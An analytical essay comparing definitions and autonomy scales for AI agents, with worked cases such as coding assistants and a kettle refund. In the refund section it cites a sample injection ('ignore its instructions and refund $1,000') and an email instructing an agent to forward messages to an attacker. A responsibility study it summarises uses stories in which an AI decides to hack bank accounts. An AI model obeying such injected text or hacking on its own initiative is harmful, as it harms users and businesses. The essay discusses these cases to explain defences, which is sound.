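The supervised coding assistant chooses for itself which files to read and which tests to run, but it can't act without approval. A payroll program may pay hundreds of people without anyone confirming the payments, but its designer fixed every step. The overnight assistant chooses its own steps and carries them out without approval.

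Neither assistant chooses the overall goal. Each sets smaller goals, such as installing a missing package, but only as means to the repair the programmer requested. Both are also less autonomous in their upkeep than a thermostat, which can run for years without attention. They need a company's servers, a paid account and valid passwords, and if a password expires, the overnight assistant may get nothing more done until someone renews it.

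The sense of autonomy used in a definition of "AI agent" therefore determines which systems qualify. If agents must act without approval, the supervised assistant isn't one. If they must choose their own goals, neither assistant qualifies. A test of upkeep would favour the thermostat over both. Only requiring a system to choose its own means includes the two assistants and excludes the thermostat and the payroll program, as most people who use the term seem to want.

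### The OECD's four levels

The OECD's February 2026 paper on agentic AI distinguishes autonomy from agency, according to PPC Land's trade-press account, *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. In the paper, autonomy means a system's capacity to act without direct human involvement, while agency means the capacity to set goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt strategically. A thermostat or a basic self-driving car can have autonomy without agency.

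A coding assistant is hard to classify by this standard. It reasons over many steps and adapts when a test fails, but its main goal comes from the programmer. Whether it has agency depends on whether "independent goal formulation" includes the smaller goals it sets along the way. If those smaller goals don't count, many products called AI agents have no agency.

Other writers define the two words differently. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, describes agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. Under this definition, a system can have agency without setting its own goals. Calling a product "high agency" therefore means little unless the writer defines the term.

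The OECD's paper also describes four levels of what it calls action autonomy. They appeared earlier in the OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022), which took them from aviation research of the 1980s:

- No-action autonomy: the system makes recommendations, and a person uses or ignores them.
- Low-action autonomy: the system acts if a person agrees.
- Medium-action autonomy: the system acts unless a person vetoes the action.
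- High-action autonomy: the system acts without human involvement.

These levels measure only how much approval a system needs before it acts, so a thermostat can reach the top level, while an assistant that plans an entire software repair ranks near the bottom if it has to ask before each command.

The low and medium levels differ in what the system does when the person says nothing. The supervised assistant waits, so its action autonomy is low. The overnight assistant carries on, and a stop command would work, so its action autonomy is nominally medium. But the programmer has gone home, and a veto gives little protection when nobody is there to use it, so in practice the system operates at the high level. The version with no working stop command is at the high level no matter how many people are watching.

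The 2022 framework refers to a system's output leading to an action "prescribed by humans". That description suits a system that produces one recommendation at a time, such as whether to grant a loan. A coding assistant takes many kinds of action in one job. A developer might let it read files freely but require consent before it deletes any, and a single level of autonomy for the whole system would hide that difference.

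People also find the levels hard to apply. When the OECD tested its framework in 2021, 151 people each classified one of seven AI systems. On the autonomy question, which had three possible answers, average agreement was only 56%. Agreement was high for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, and low for a credit-scoring system. One likely reason is that a bank can either give the credit score to an employee who makes the decision or let the score trigger a refusal automatically. The same software would then have different levels of autonomy at different banks.

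### Levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it processes calculations in the background all day unsupervised.

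Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user. They illustrate the levels with one imagined agent, which has a fixed model, a fixed set of tools and a computer it shares with the user. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers code completions. |
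| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks the user about direction and sources. The user can pause it and request changes but not take control. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for logins, access keys and confirmation of the report's format. |
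| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, since the model, tools and surroundings stay the same throughout. This holds for reducing autonomy, because a developer can always make a capable agent ask more often. But capability limits how far a developer can usefully increase autonomy. A weak agent with no approval steps will fail at a hard task without asking anyone. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and they expect less capable agents to work alone only on simple, well-defined tasks.

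The supervised coding assistant is hard to place on this scale because the levels combine who plans the work with how often the system needs consent, and these can vary separately. Feng and colleagues write that a capable agent has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. But the programmer acts as an approver, which is level 4, and the assistant does all the planning, which doesn't happen at level 1.

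They also propose that an outside body should issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, the body would first run it on a set of tasks with no user involved. If the agent passed a chosen threshold, it would count as level 5. Otherwise a user would give approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent passed.

This procedure would separate the two coding assistants correctly. The supervised one would get stuck at its first command in the round without a user and pass once someone gave approvals. But the result also depends on capability. If the overnight assistant had a much weaker model, it would still run until morning without waiting for anyone, but its repairs would fail the tests, and it would be assigned a lower level if a user's advice could help it pass. Raising the pass mark from 50% to 90% could also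 lower an agent's level with no change in its design. Counting how often a system waits for a person, and checking what it does if no answer comes, would measure autonomy more directly.

### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems on five levels by how much the model controls what the program does next. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At the second, the model picks between two branches that a developer has written. At the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it also chooses whether to continue and what to do next. At the fifth, which they call fully autonomous, the model writes new code and the system runs it.

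They collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, sorted the claimed benefits and risks by the value at stake, and considered how each would change with the level of autonomy. For some values, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. A more autonomous agent can give more help, but it can also replace employees or encourage people to rely on it too much. For other values, autonomy makes an existing weakness worse. A language model's factual mistake is only a wrong sentence at the lowest level, but at higher levels it can lead the agent to choose the wrong tool and then make a chain of further errors.

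"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues against building any system with complete freedom to write and run code, because it could override human control. The paper's greatest concern is safety. For example, an attacker could instruct an agent to leak confidential information, then use that information to ruin the user's reputation or finances and to find more victims. The paper favors semi-autonomous systems, which leave some control with people.

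The proposal would ban either most coding assistants or only the few that run without limits, depending on which of their descriptions one uses. Their table of levels puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top and lists the system as in control. That covers the supervised coding assistant, even though a person can refuse every command. Their text describes a fully autonomous system more narrowly, as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". The supervised assistant doesn't fit that description, and the overnight one may not either if the programmer has confined it to a single project.

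Whether a system can write code is also a poor guide to how much harm it can do. An agent that can only call prewritten functions is below the top level, but if one of those functions transfers money, the agent could do more damage than a code-writing agent confined to a test machine with no network connection.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they argue that careful development may be justified where an agent works in a closed environment and can't affect the outside world. They add that some tasks may be so complex that a user's corrections make the result worse.

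Semi-autonomous agents also complicate the view that risk rises with autonomy. Some companies' safety frameworks treat an agent's ability to earn money unaided as a warning sign. A fully autonomous (level 5) agent might be able to do this when a semi-autonomous (level 4) agent can't. But if the level 4 agent needs only a single click of approval, the two are about equally risky. Users who approve dozens of requests a day may also stop reading them. This weakens the case that semi-autonomous systems are much better, though it doesn't make full autonomy any safer.

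I would put the remaining disagreement down to evidence, since neither paper measures how often agents at different levels cause harm.

The three scales place the later test cases as follows. The verdicts come from applying each scale as worded.

| Case | OECD | Feng and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues, table of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised coding assistant | Low | Low by their remark on consulting, level 4 by the user's role | Fully autonomous |
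| Overnight coding assistant | Medium, or high if nobody is watching | Level 5 | Fully autonomous |
| Overnight assistant, no working stop | High | Beyond level 5, which includes an off-switch | Fully autonomous |

### Levels or a change of structure

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that ranking systems in this way is a mistake. They call it the "levels of autonomy" fallacy and find it in several official texts, including the EU's AI Act. They object that a scale of human involvement treats a chatbot and a system that operates other software as if they differed only in how closely a person was watching. In their view, autonomy comes from a change in the system's structure. A language model on its own produces one output and stops, and developers make it agentic by running it in an agent loop.

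A chatbot that can only answer questions won't start repairing software if everyone stops supervising it. It will wait for the next question, because reducing supervision doesn't give it the ability to act on the result of its last step.

The structural account misses a difference between the two coding assistants. Both run the same loop, so they are equally autonomous on this account, yet only one can delete a directory while its programmer is asleep. Osmond and Jego also describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of a command. The supervised assistant has such a step before every command, so it is autonomous on the structural account but not by this second description.

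The amount of confirmation required can also vary. If a repair takes forty commands, the developer can require consent for all forty, only the five that delete something, or none. Osmond and Jego themselves use terms of degree, calling a model with a loop and write access to a database "highly agentic" and referring elsewhere to "Level 3 autonomous agents".

The payroll program has no loop, but it acts without approval because nobody confirms its payments. That kind of autonomy therefore doesn't require a loop. A loop lets a system choose its next step based on the last result, which is part of choosing the means, a different kind of autonomy.

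Both sides are right about different things, because a system either has a loop or doesn't, while how many of its actions need consent is a matter of degree. Using a single scale for everything called autonomy is a problem. The payroll program needs less approval than the supervised assistant but can't choose how to do its task, so ranking the two overall requires deciding which sense of autonomy counts for more.

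### How people assign responsibility

Whether an AI chose the means or the goal may also affect whom people hold responsible when something goes wrong. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this in five online experiments with participants from the UK and the US. Participants read a short story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI each caused the losses and deserved blame. They also answered questions about how foreseeable the outcome was and how likely it would have been without each contribution.

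In the first experiment, with 50 participants, the user asked the AI to generate money and the AI decided to hack accounts. Participants gave the AI an average rating of 80.4 for causing the losses and the user 42.2. The effect size was 0.78, meaning the average gap between the two ratings was 0.78 times the standard deviation of that gap across participants. Participants also blamed the AI more, at 78.4 compared with 45 for the user.

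The second experiment gave three groups different versions of the story. In one, the user told the AI to make money by hacking. Another repeated the original story. In the third, the AI came up with the goal as well, having concluded that money would increase its influence in society. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people but list group sizes of 54, 56 and 52, which add up to 162. The discrepancy is too small to matter much. The ratings for causing the losses were:

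| Who chose what | AI | User | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 0.52, towards the user |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 0.69, towards the AI |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 0.58, towards the AI |

Responsibility ratings shifted sharply towards the AI when it chose the means. They hardly changed when it also chose the goal, and the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. A small effect could easily go undetected in groups of this size, but a large one would probably have shown up.

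The first of these shifts is hard to interpret because the user who specified the means asked for a crime, while the user who left them open made an innocent request. Participants may have been responding to the user's intentions rather than the AI's freedom. A story in which the user wants a crime but leaves the method to the AI would help separate these explanations.

Carro and Lagnado favour an explanation based on autonomy, partly because of earlier research by Cheung and colleagues on chains of two people. Participants generally saw the person who carried out an instruction as the cause, but when an AI carried it out, they chose the person who gave it, perhaps because they assumed that a person could have refused and the AI could not.

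The third experiment swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to hack accounts and the person did it, the person's average rating was about 83 and the AI's about 57, so the human was rated higher whether giving the order or carrying it out. When the AI asked only for money and the person decided to hack, the person's rating rose above 90 and the AI's fell below 30. These results fit the idea that people see AI systems as less free than humans, but they also fit a simpler tendency to hold a human responsible whenever a guilty one is involved.

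In the remaining experiments, Carro and Lagnado added more parties to the story. Including the company that developed the AI lowered the ratings for the user but left those for the AI largely unchanged. They then split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the ratings for causing the losses were 78.4 for the tool, 68.7 for the model and 25.0 for the user. The user's rating was about half what it had been for the same request when the story described a single AI system.

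## Tool use and control over the order of steps

Software developers usually define agents by whether the system chooses how to reach its goal. They ask whether the programmer sets the order of the steps in advance or the model decides it while the program runs.

The best-known version of this test comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which first appeared in 2024. Anthropic uses "agentic systems" to cover both workflows, in which code written in advance determines when the model and the tools run, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use.

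Anthropic has since published two more definitions. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) keeps the test but describes an agent as "an AI model" that directs its own processes, then lists the model as only one of an agent's four components. The phrase is probably loose wording, since an agent can't be both the model and something that contains the model. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drops the test and defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, regardless of who chooses their order. The researchers needed something they could count, and they could see individual tool calls from customers' software but had no reliable way to join them into complete runs.

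LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, the order in which its steps run. Its co-founder Harrison Chase gave this definition in *What is an agent?* and admitted that it wasn't perfect. Ou (2026), in *What is an AI agent?*, keeps the definition and adds a six-level scale: hand-written code, a single model call, a fixed chain of calls, a router (where the model picks a branch), a state machine (where it moves among steps that a developer has defined) and an autonomous agent that builds and remembers its own tools.

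The two companies disagree about routers. Ou considers a simple router slightly agentic, while Anthropic lists routing among the workflows. They would therefore classify the scripted support bot, whose model only sorts the first message, differently. Anthropic's line between workflows and agents is also blurry, because one of its workflows looks a lot like an agent. In that workflow, a central model splits a job into subtasks nobody defined in advance and hands them to other models. Anthropic recommends it for coding products that change many files.

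OpenAI's practical guide does not count applications as agents if they contain a model but don't use it to control the workflow, such as simple chatbots and programs that classify the mood of a text. The guide uses "workflow" to mean any sequence of steps that achieves the user's goal, so an agent by its definition carries out a workflow, whereas Anthropic uses the word for the alternative to an agent.

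Under OpenAI's current course for developers, answering questions isn't enough to make a system an agent, but the model doesn't have to control the order of steps. An agent needs instructions, guardrails and tools for acting on the user's behalf, all of which a fixed script with a model in it could have. OpenAI's examples don't clarify the definition either, since the first agent in its practical guide is a "weather agent" whose only tool looks up the weather, which wouldn't qualify under the course's rule.

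In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) proposed a shorter definition after collecting 211 definitions on Twitter: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison includes the goal to show that the loop has a stopping condition. The goal need not come from a person, since one model can set a goal for another. His definition doesn't require a separate memory, because the results of earlier steps stay in the conversation.

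Taken literally, the formula would include a script that calls the same three tools in a loop until a queue is empty. Willison's 2026 version, in *What is agentic engineering?*, excludes such a script by explaining that the agent is software that calls a model and then runs whatever tools the model requests.

### One refund, two designs

Anthropic uses customer refunds to illustrate both designs. Suppose a customer buys two kettles for $40 each, one arrives cracked, and the customer writes to ask for the money back. A shop could handle this with a workflow:

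1. A model sorts the message into the category "refund request".
2. Code takes the order number from the contact form and looks up the order.
3. Code checks that the order is less than 30 days old and cost less than $100.
4. If so, code refunds the order. If not, it passes the request to an employee.
5. A model writes the reply.

The customer gets $80 back, because the developer never wrote a branch for orders that are only partly faulty.

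In the agent version, the same model receives the message, the shop's refund policy, and tools for searching orders, writing to the customer and issuing refunds. It looks up the order, finds two kettles, and asks the customer whether the other one works. When the customer says it does, the model requests a $40 refund. If the customer had mistyped the order number, the workflow's lookup would have failed, but the model could have searched by email address.

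This flexibility can make limits less reliable. The workflow enforces the 30-day limit in code, but the agent may have it only as a sentence in its instructions, and the model could make an exception. OpenAI's guide includes a sample attack in which a user tells the system to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. In the workflow, that message could affect only the category and the wording of the reply, but in the agent it could lead to a payment unless the refund tool rejects any amount above the price of the order. A developer can therefore enforce a limit in code without fixing the order of the steps.

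| Decision | Workflow | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| What the message is about | Model | Model |
| Which step comes next | Developer | Model |
| How much to refund | Developer | Model, within the tool's limits |
| What to do if a lookup fails | Developer | Model |
| When the job is finished | Developer | Model, up to a cap on turns |
| Which tools exist | Developer | Developer |
| Which calls need a person's consent | Developer | Developer or user |

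Some of these entries can change. Trivedy (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that a model that can write and run code can make new tools as it works. Trivedy also describes the Ralph loop, which takes the decision to stop away from the model. When the model tries to finish, the software intercepts the attempt and resends the original request, so that the model continues until it meets a completion goal.

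Many real systems combine the two designs. According to *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), developers increasingly place agents inside a fixed outer sequence, and still prefer fixed sequences where regulation or auditing requires them. The kettle shop could let a model decide how to investigate each complaint and have code handle the payment. Filling in the table for that system would be more informative than calling it an agent or a workflow.

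### Are tools necessary or sufficient?

Three cases help to separate using tools from choosing steps. A search-only chatbot chooses its own searches but can change nothing. A text-only adviser has no tools, and a person carries out what it recommends. A fixed script has a dozen tools and one model call, and always runs in the same order. Applying each definition as worded gives these results:

| Definition | Search-only chatbot | Text-only adviser | Fixed script |
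|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first published in 2024 | Agent | Doubtful | Workflow |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| Ou | Agent | Doubtful | Not an agent |
| OpenAI, practical guide | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| OpenAI, course for developers | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| Willison | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |

If an agent must control the order of its steps, having tools isn't enough to make a system an agent. The fixed script has tools, but it counts as an agent only under the two definitions that don't depend on who chooses the steps. Adding more tools would make it more useful, and possibly more dangerous, but wouldn't give the model any more control over what happens.

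A model that only gives advice is harder to classify. Suppose a shop employee describes the kettle complaint to a model in a chat window. The model recommends looking up the order, and the employee does so and pastes in the result. The model then recommends a $40 refund, and the employee pays it. The model has chosen every step, and the employee has done by hand what the software does in an agent loop. If the employee follows every recommendation, the result will be the same as the agent's.

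The main difference is that nothing happens unless the employee acts. That is also true of the supervised coding assistant, although there the person only has to press a key and the software does the rest. OpenAI's sample applications include a "support agent" whose suggestions an employee accepts or rejects. So a language model can make choices without tools, but it needs tools to carry them out itself.

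Even that limited claim fails outside language models. A robot vacuum cleaner's program can run its motors without calling other software, and Bent counts the vacuum as an agent. Bent also complains that recent definitions focus on language models and overlook the rest of the field. More generally, an agent needs some way to put its choices into effect, which is what Russell and Norvig meant by actuators.

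### Reading and changing

The definitions disagree about the search-only chatbot for a different reason. It controls its own steps, so whether it is an agent depends, as in the SharePoint dispute, on whether looking things up counts as acting. The statistician Hadley Wickham's definition, which the blog post *What is an Agent?* quotes from a 2025 workshop, requires both "a read tool and a write tool". Bent also requires a system to make lasting changes to its environment, as well as to pursue goals over several steps and keep track of the state of things. Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case that depends on what the tools do.

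OpenAI separates data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which update records or send messages. It advises developers to rate each tool's risk by whether it can write, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Liu finds that developers of different systems independently chose to let a model run several reads at once but to control writes more tightly, because simultaneous writes can leave a result that nobody can reproduce.

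Retries can also repeat an action that should happen only once. If the connection drops after the shop refunds the $40 but before the confirmation arrives, the system may send the request again. Looking up the order twice does no harm, but a second refund costs the shop another $40. The refund tool therefore has to recognise a repeated request, for example by its reference number.

Some tools can both read and change things. A command line can list files or delete them, so someone has to classify each call rather than each tool. Reading can also send data outside the system. A search query goes to another company's servers, and a web address that the model requests could contain a customer's details. Hostile instructions also get in through what the model reads. Anthropic gives the example of an email in a user's inbox with instructions to forward the last ten messages to an attacker. A system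 that can only read the inbox can't forward them, though the email might still distort its answers.

Irreversible changes seem to be rare so far. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public service, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, and it couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo most edits, and long coding jobs count more in the sample because they contain more calls. The figure is therefore weak evidence about a system whose main job is to pay refunds.

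A system doesn't seem to need a write tool to be an agent. Consider a research system that plans and runs 200 searches, changing direction as it learns. If a write tool were required, this system would not count as an agent until its developer let it save a file, which is an odd place to draw the line. It seems better to call it an agent with read-only access, which also makes clear what it can do. Requiring a write tool does make sense when deciding which systems need approval steps.

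### Is the agent the model or the system?

Most of these definitions describe a whole system rather than the model alone. A model's request for a tool is only text, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, and nothing happens until the surrounding software runs the tool. Feng and colleagues accordingly define agents as compound software systems that include one or more models.

Trivedy's equation, "Agent = Model + Harness", defines an agent too broadly. The harness is everything that isn't the model, and Trivedy notes that even a chatbot needs software to store the conversation and send it back to the model with every new message, so every chatbot would count as an agent. Liu more precisely distinguishes a workflow, whose code specifies the steps, from an agent harness, whose code specifies the conditions under which the model may choose the steps.

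The harness also strongly affects how well a system works. In an early demonstration that Liu cites, putting GPT-3.5 in an iterative loop raised its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 48.1% to 95.1%. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored lower than that when it answered directly. More recently, Trivedy's team moved its coding agent from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, by changing only the harness.

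Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, make the best case for locating the agent in the model. They contrast two designs. In the older, pipeline-based one, the system's action `a` is

`a = f_pipeline(π_θ)`

where `π_θ` is the model's policy (its rule for choosing actions), `θ` stands for the model's weights, and `f_pipeline` is external logic that constrains what the policy can do. In the newer, "model-native" design,

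`π_agent ≡ π_θ`

so the agent's policy simply is the model's. Developers get there by reinforcement learning on whole tasks, so the model learns which steps to take without anyone writing them down.

AI research assistants show the difference. Google's early Deep Research product followed a sequence of steps set by its engineers to manage its rounds of searching and write the report, while OpenAI trained a model to plan the research itself. Trivedy also gives evidence for this view, despite the equation. Developers now train the models in Claude Code and Codex together with their harnesses, so some of the behavior that used to be set in code is now in the models' weights, and changing how a file-editing tool works can make such a model perform worse.

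Sang and colleagues are right that the choice of steps increasingly comes from the model itself. But a policy only selects actions, so a model trained to search still needs software to run the search. Their categories are also less distinct than the equations suggest. They count a prompt as part of the pipeline, and coding assistants typically come with long sets of standing instructions, so few real products can be purely model-native.

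The refund example shows what the harness and the model each contribute. Even the most thoroughly trained model available can only sort messages at the first step of the workflow, but the same model with the same weights can search orders and pay customers in the agent loop. So whether something is an agent depends on the system. If a different model is put in the loop, the available actions stay the same, but one model may ask about the second kettle while another may refund both. Testing the old model or inspecting the harness would not reveal this difference.

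## Threshold, degree or profile: how the properties combine

Most definitions of an AI agent use several of these properties but combine them in different ways. A checklist counts a system as an agent only if it has every property. A single scale combines the properties into one degree of "agenticness". A profile scores each property separately.

If `x₁, …, xₙ` are a system's scores on `n` properties, a checklist has the form

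`agent if x₁ ≥ t₁ and … and xₙ ≥ tₙ`

where each `t` is the lowest acceptable score on that property. The simplest single scale is a weighted sum,

`agenticness = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ`

where the weights `w` set how much each property counts. On a checklist that includes goals, a system without one is never an agent, however much it can do. On a scale, it can make up for the missing goal with a high score on something else.

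### What 18 definitions mention

In a February 2026 paper, the OECD compared definitions of AI agents with the elements of its own definition of an AI system. PPC Land reports that all 18 sources mention objectives and outputs, and the outputs are usually actions. Most also mention autonomy. Influence on the environment and adaptiveness appear often but not always, and inference is often only implied. Only four sources mention data or input.

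The tally is good evidence of how people use the term. A new definition that left out objectives would differ from all 18 sources, and its author would have to explain why.

The count is much weaker evidence of what an agent needs. An agent with no input couldn't respond to anything, so the low count for input probably means that most writers took it for granted. Every source mentions objectives and outputs, but under the OECD's definition every AI system has them, including a spam filter, so they can't separate agents from other AI systems. The OECD also chose its headings in advance, and a requirement that an agent stop when told to has no obvious place among them. Writers also borrow from one another, so 18 sources that agree may represent far fewer independent opinions.

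Counting separate features also can't settle how to combine them, because two definitions could mention the same five features, one as a checklist and the other as a scale, and have the same count.

### Agenticness as a matter of degree

Most current graded accounts come from two 2023 papers. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and names four characteristics that increase it: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions take effect without a person in between.

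Later that year Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which made "agenticness" a common term. A system has more of it the better it can adapt and achieve complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. This gives four dimensions:

- Goal complexity: a system that can edit a picture and write a caption for it scores higher than one that only classifies pictures.
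- Environmental complexity: a system that can cope with any board game scores higher than one that only plays chess.
- Adaptability: the system can respond to circumstances that nobody anticipated.
- Independent execution: the system needs little human intervention along the way.

The two lists overlap. Bent matches independent execution with directness of impact, and goal complexity with long-term planning.

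Later writers have used these dimensions both as a single scale and as a profile. The consultancy EY (2026) describes six capabilities that together influence a system's "level of agenticness". Two are primary (performing complex tasks and operating independently) and four are secondary (generality, adaptability, environmental complexity and impact). A single level is easy to report to a company's board, but a board that knows only the level can't tell whether the company should add approval steps, take away tools or test the system in more situations.

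In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) consider the four dimensions separately and identify environmental complexity and adaptability as the ones that make a system unreliable in use, because real environments produce situations that nobody tested and current systems often fail to adapt to them. If they are right, a total score would combine two dimensions that matter for reliability with two that don't.

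Their reasons for leaving out the other two are less convincing. They conclude that complex goals cause no trouble after release because they assume that all earlier testing went perfectly, which they admit is impossible in practice. They also measure reliability by the share of tasks a system completes correctly. Autonomy could easily affect that share, since a programmer who reads every command can catch a mistake before it runs.

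### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

The most detailed profile comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They compared seven definitions from computer science and chose four properties, autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each with levels from 0 to 5. They concede that not every definition mentions generality.

Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control, and its levels follow those for self-driving cars. Goal complexity is lowest when a system has no goal. At level 1 the system pursues a single goal directly, at level 3 it breaks a complex goal into subgoals, and at level 5 it can also generate its own goals. Generality ranges from one task, such as playing a single game, to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

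Efficacy is a system's power to affect its surroundings, and its level depends on how much the system can change and where it operates. In a "mediated" environment, the system affects the outside world only through people.

| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

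Below the top row, each entry is the sum of a number for impact (1, 2 or 3) and a number for the environment (0, 1 or 2). Complete control of a video game therefore scores the same as slight control of a physical machine. So one of the four scores is itself a total, which hides the kind of difference a profile is meant to show. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the table initial guidance and say the relative weights may need adjusting.

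The framework has a threshold as well as graded scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that an entity without a goal is not an agent, and neither is one that can't interact with and influence an environment. A system that scores zero on goal complexity or efficacy is therefore not an agent, whatever its other scores.

However, the efficacy condition excludes very little. ChatGPT-3.5 had no tools but still receives a 2 for efficacy, because its answers can influence what people think and decide. By that reasoning, any program whose output someone reads has some efficacy.

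### Scoring the test cases

The table scores the first six test cases on the four dimensions. Where possible, the scores follow those Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave their own examples. They gave ChatGPT-3.5, for instance, 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools 3, 3, 4 and 3. A question mark means the score is a judgement call because the wording of the levels supports more than one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add up their scores, so the last column gives totals only to test the effect of doing so.

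| Case | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1? | 3 | 1? | 1 | 6 |
| Payroll program | 1? | 2? | 0? | 1 | 4 |
| Scripted support bot | 1? | 2 | 0? | 1 | 4 |
| Chatbot with web search | 2? | 2 | 3? | 3? | 10 |
| Supervised coding assistant | 2? | 3 | 4 | 2? | 11 |
| Overnight coding assistant | 4? | 3? | 4 | 2? | 13 |

Fifteen of the 24 scores are judgement calls, and some could change a lot. The thermostat performs a single automated task, which fits level 1 for autonomy, but it performs all its tasks without oversight, which fits level 5. An autonomy score of 5 would bring its total to 10, the same as the chatbot's.

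Efficacy is hard to score for software because the table has columns only for simulated, mediated and physical environments. The overnight assistant fits none of them, since it changes real files with no person in between and doesn't handle physical objects. The payroll program doesn't fit either, because it does the same with bank accounts. The generality score depends on whether one rates the model or the system. The model in the coding assistants could also write contracts or plan meals, but the assistants work only on one company's code, so they get a 2.

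The payroll program and the support bot score 0 for goal complexity because, as found earlier, a script predicts their behavior better than a goal does. Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rule, neither is therefore an agent. Anyone who credits them with the simple goal their designers had in mind would score them 1, and both would qualify. Whether these two systems count as agents thus depends on the most doubtful scores in the table.

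Systems with similar totals can differ in ways that matter in practice. The chatbot and the supervised coding assistant are only one point apart, yet the chatbot can't change files. If the supervised assistant's developer let it handle most kinds of office work, its generality would rise from 2 to 4 and its total to 13, the same as the overnight assistant's. But a person would still approve every command, so the total wouldn't help someone decide whether to leave a system running unattended.

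Different weights wouldn't solve the problem. With weights `w_E` for efficacy, `w_C` for goal complexity and `w_G` for generality, the chatbot outranks the supervised assistant exactly when

`w_G > w_E + w_C`

because the two tie on autonomy, the assistant leads by one point on efficacy and goal complexity, and the chatbot leads by one on generality. Nothing about the systems tells us whether that inequality holds. It depends on what the person doing the ranking cares about. A ranking is independent of the weights only when one system scores at least as high on every dimension, as the overnight assistant does compared with the supervised one.

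A total score can also count the same thing twice, because the dimensions overlap. For example, a system that invents its own goal could score higher on both autonomy and goal complexity. In their experiments on blame, Carro and Lagnado adopted Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an agent and said they varied only autonomy, not goal complexity. But in one version of their story the AI came up with its own goal, which is the top level of goal complexity in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table.

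### A minimum plus a spectrum

Bent's proposal to redefine the diluted word "agent" combines a checklist with a profile. To meet the minimum requirements, a system must make lasting changes to the environment, pursue goals over several steps, and keep a record of the state of things. A system that meets all three then gets a level (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (staying consistent over time by maintaining and updating a memory), learning and autonomy.

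Only the two coding assistants clearly pass the checklist. The thermostat keeps no record, the payroll program and the support bot follow fixed steps, and the chatbot changes nothing outside the conversation. Because autonomy is a graded dimension rather than a requirement, the supervised assistant is an agent with low autonomy. This avoids the awkward result that a system stops being an agent when someone turns on an approval setting.

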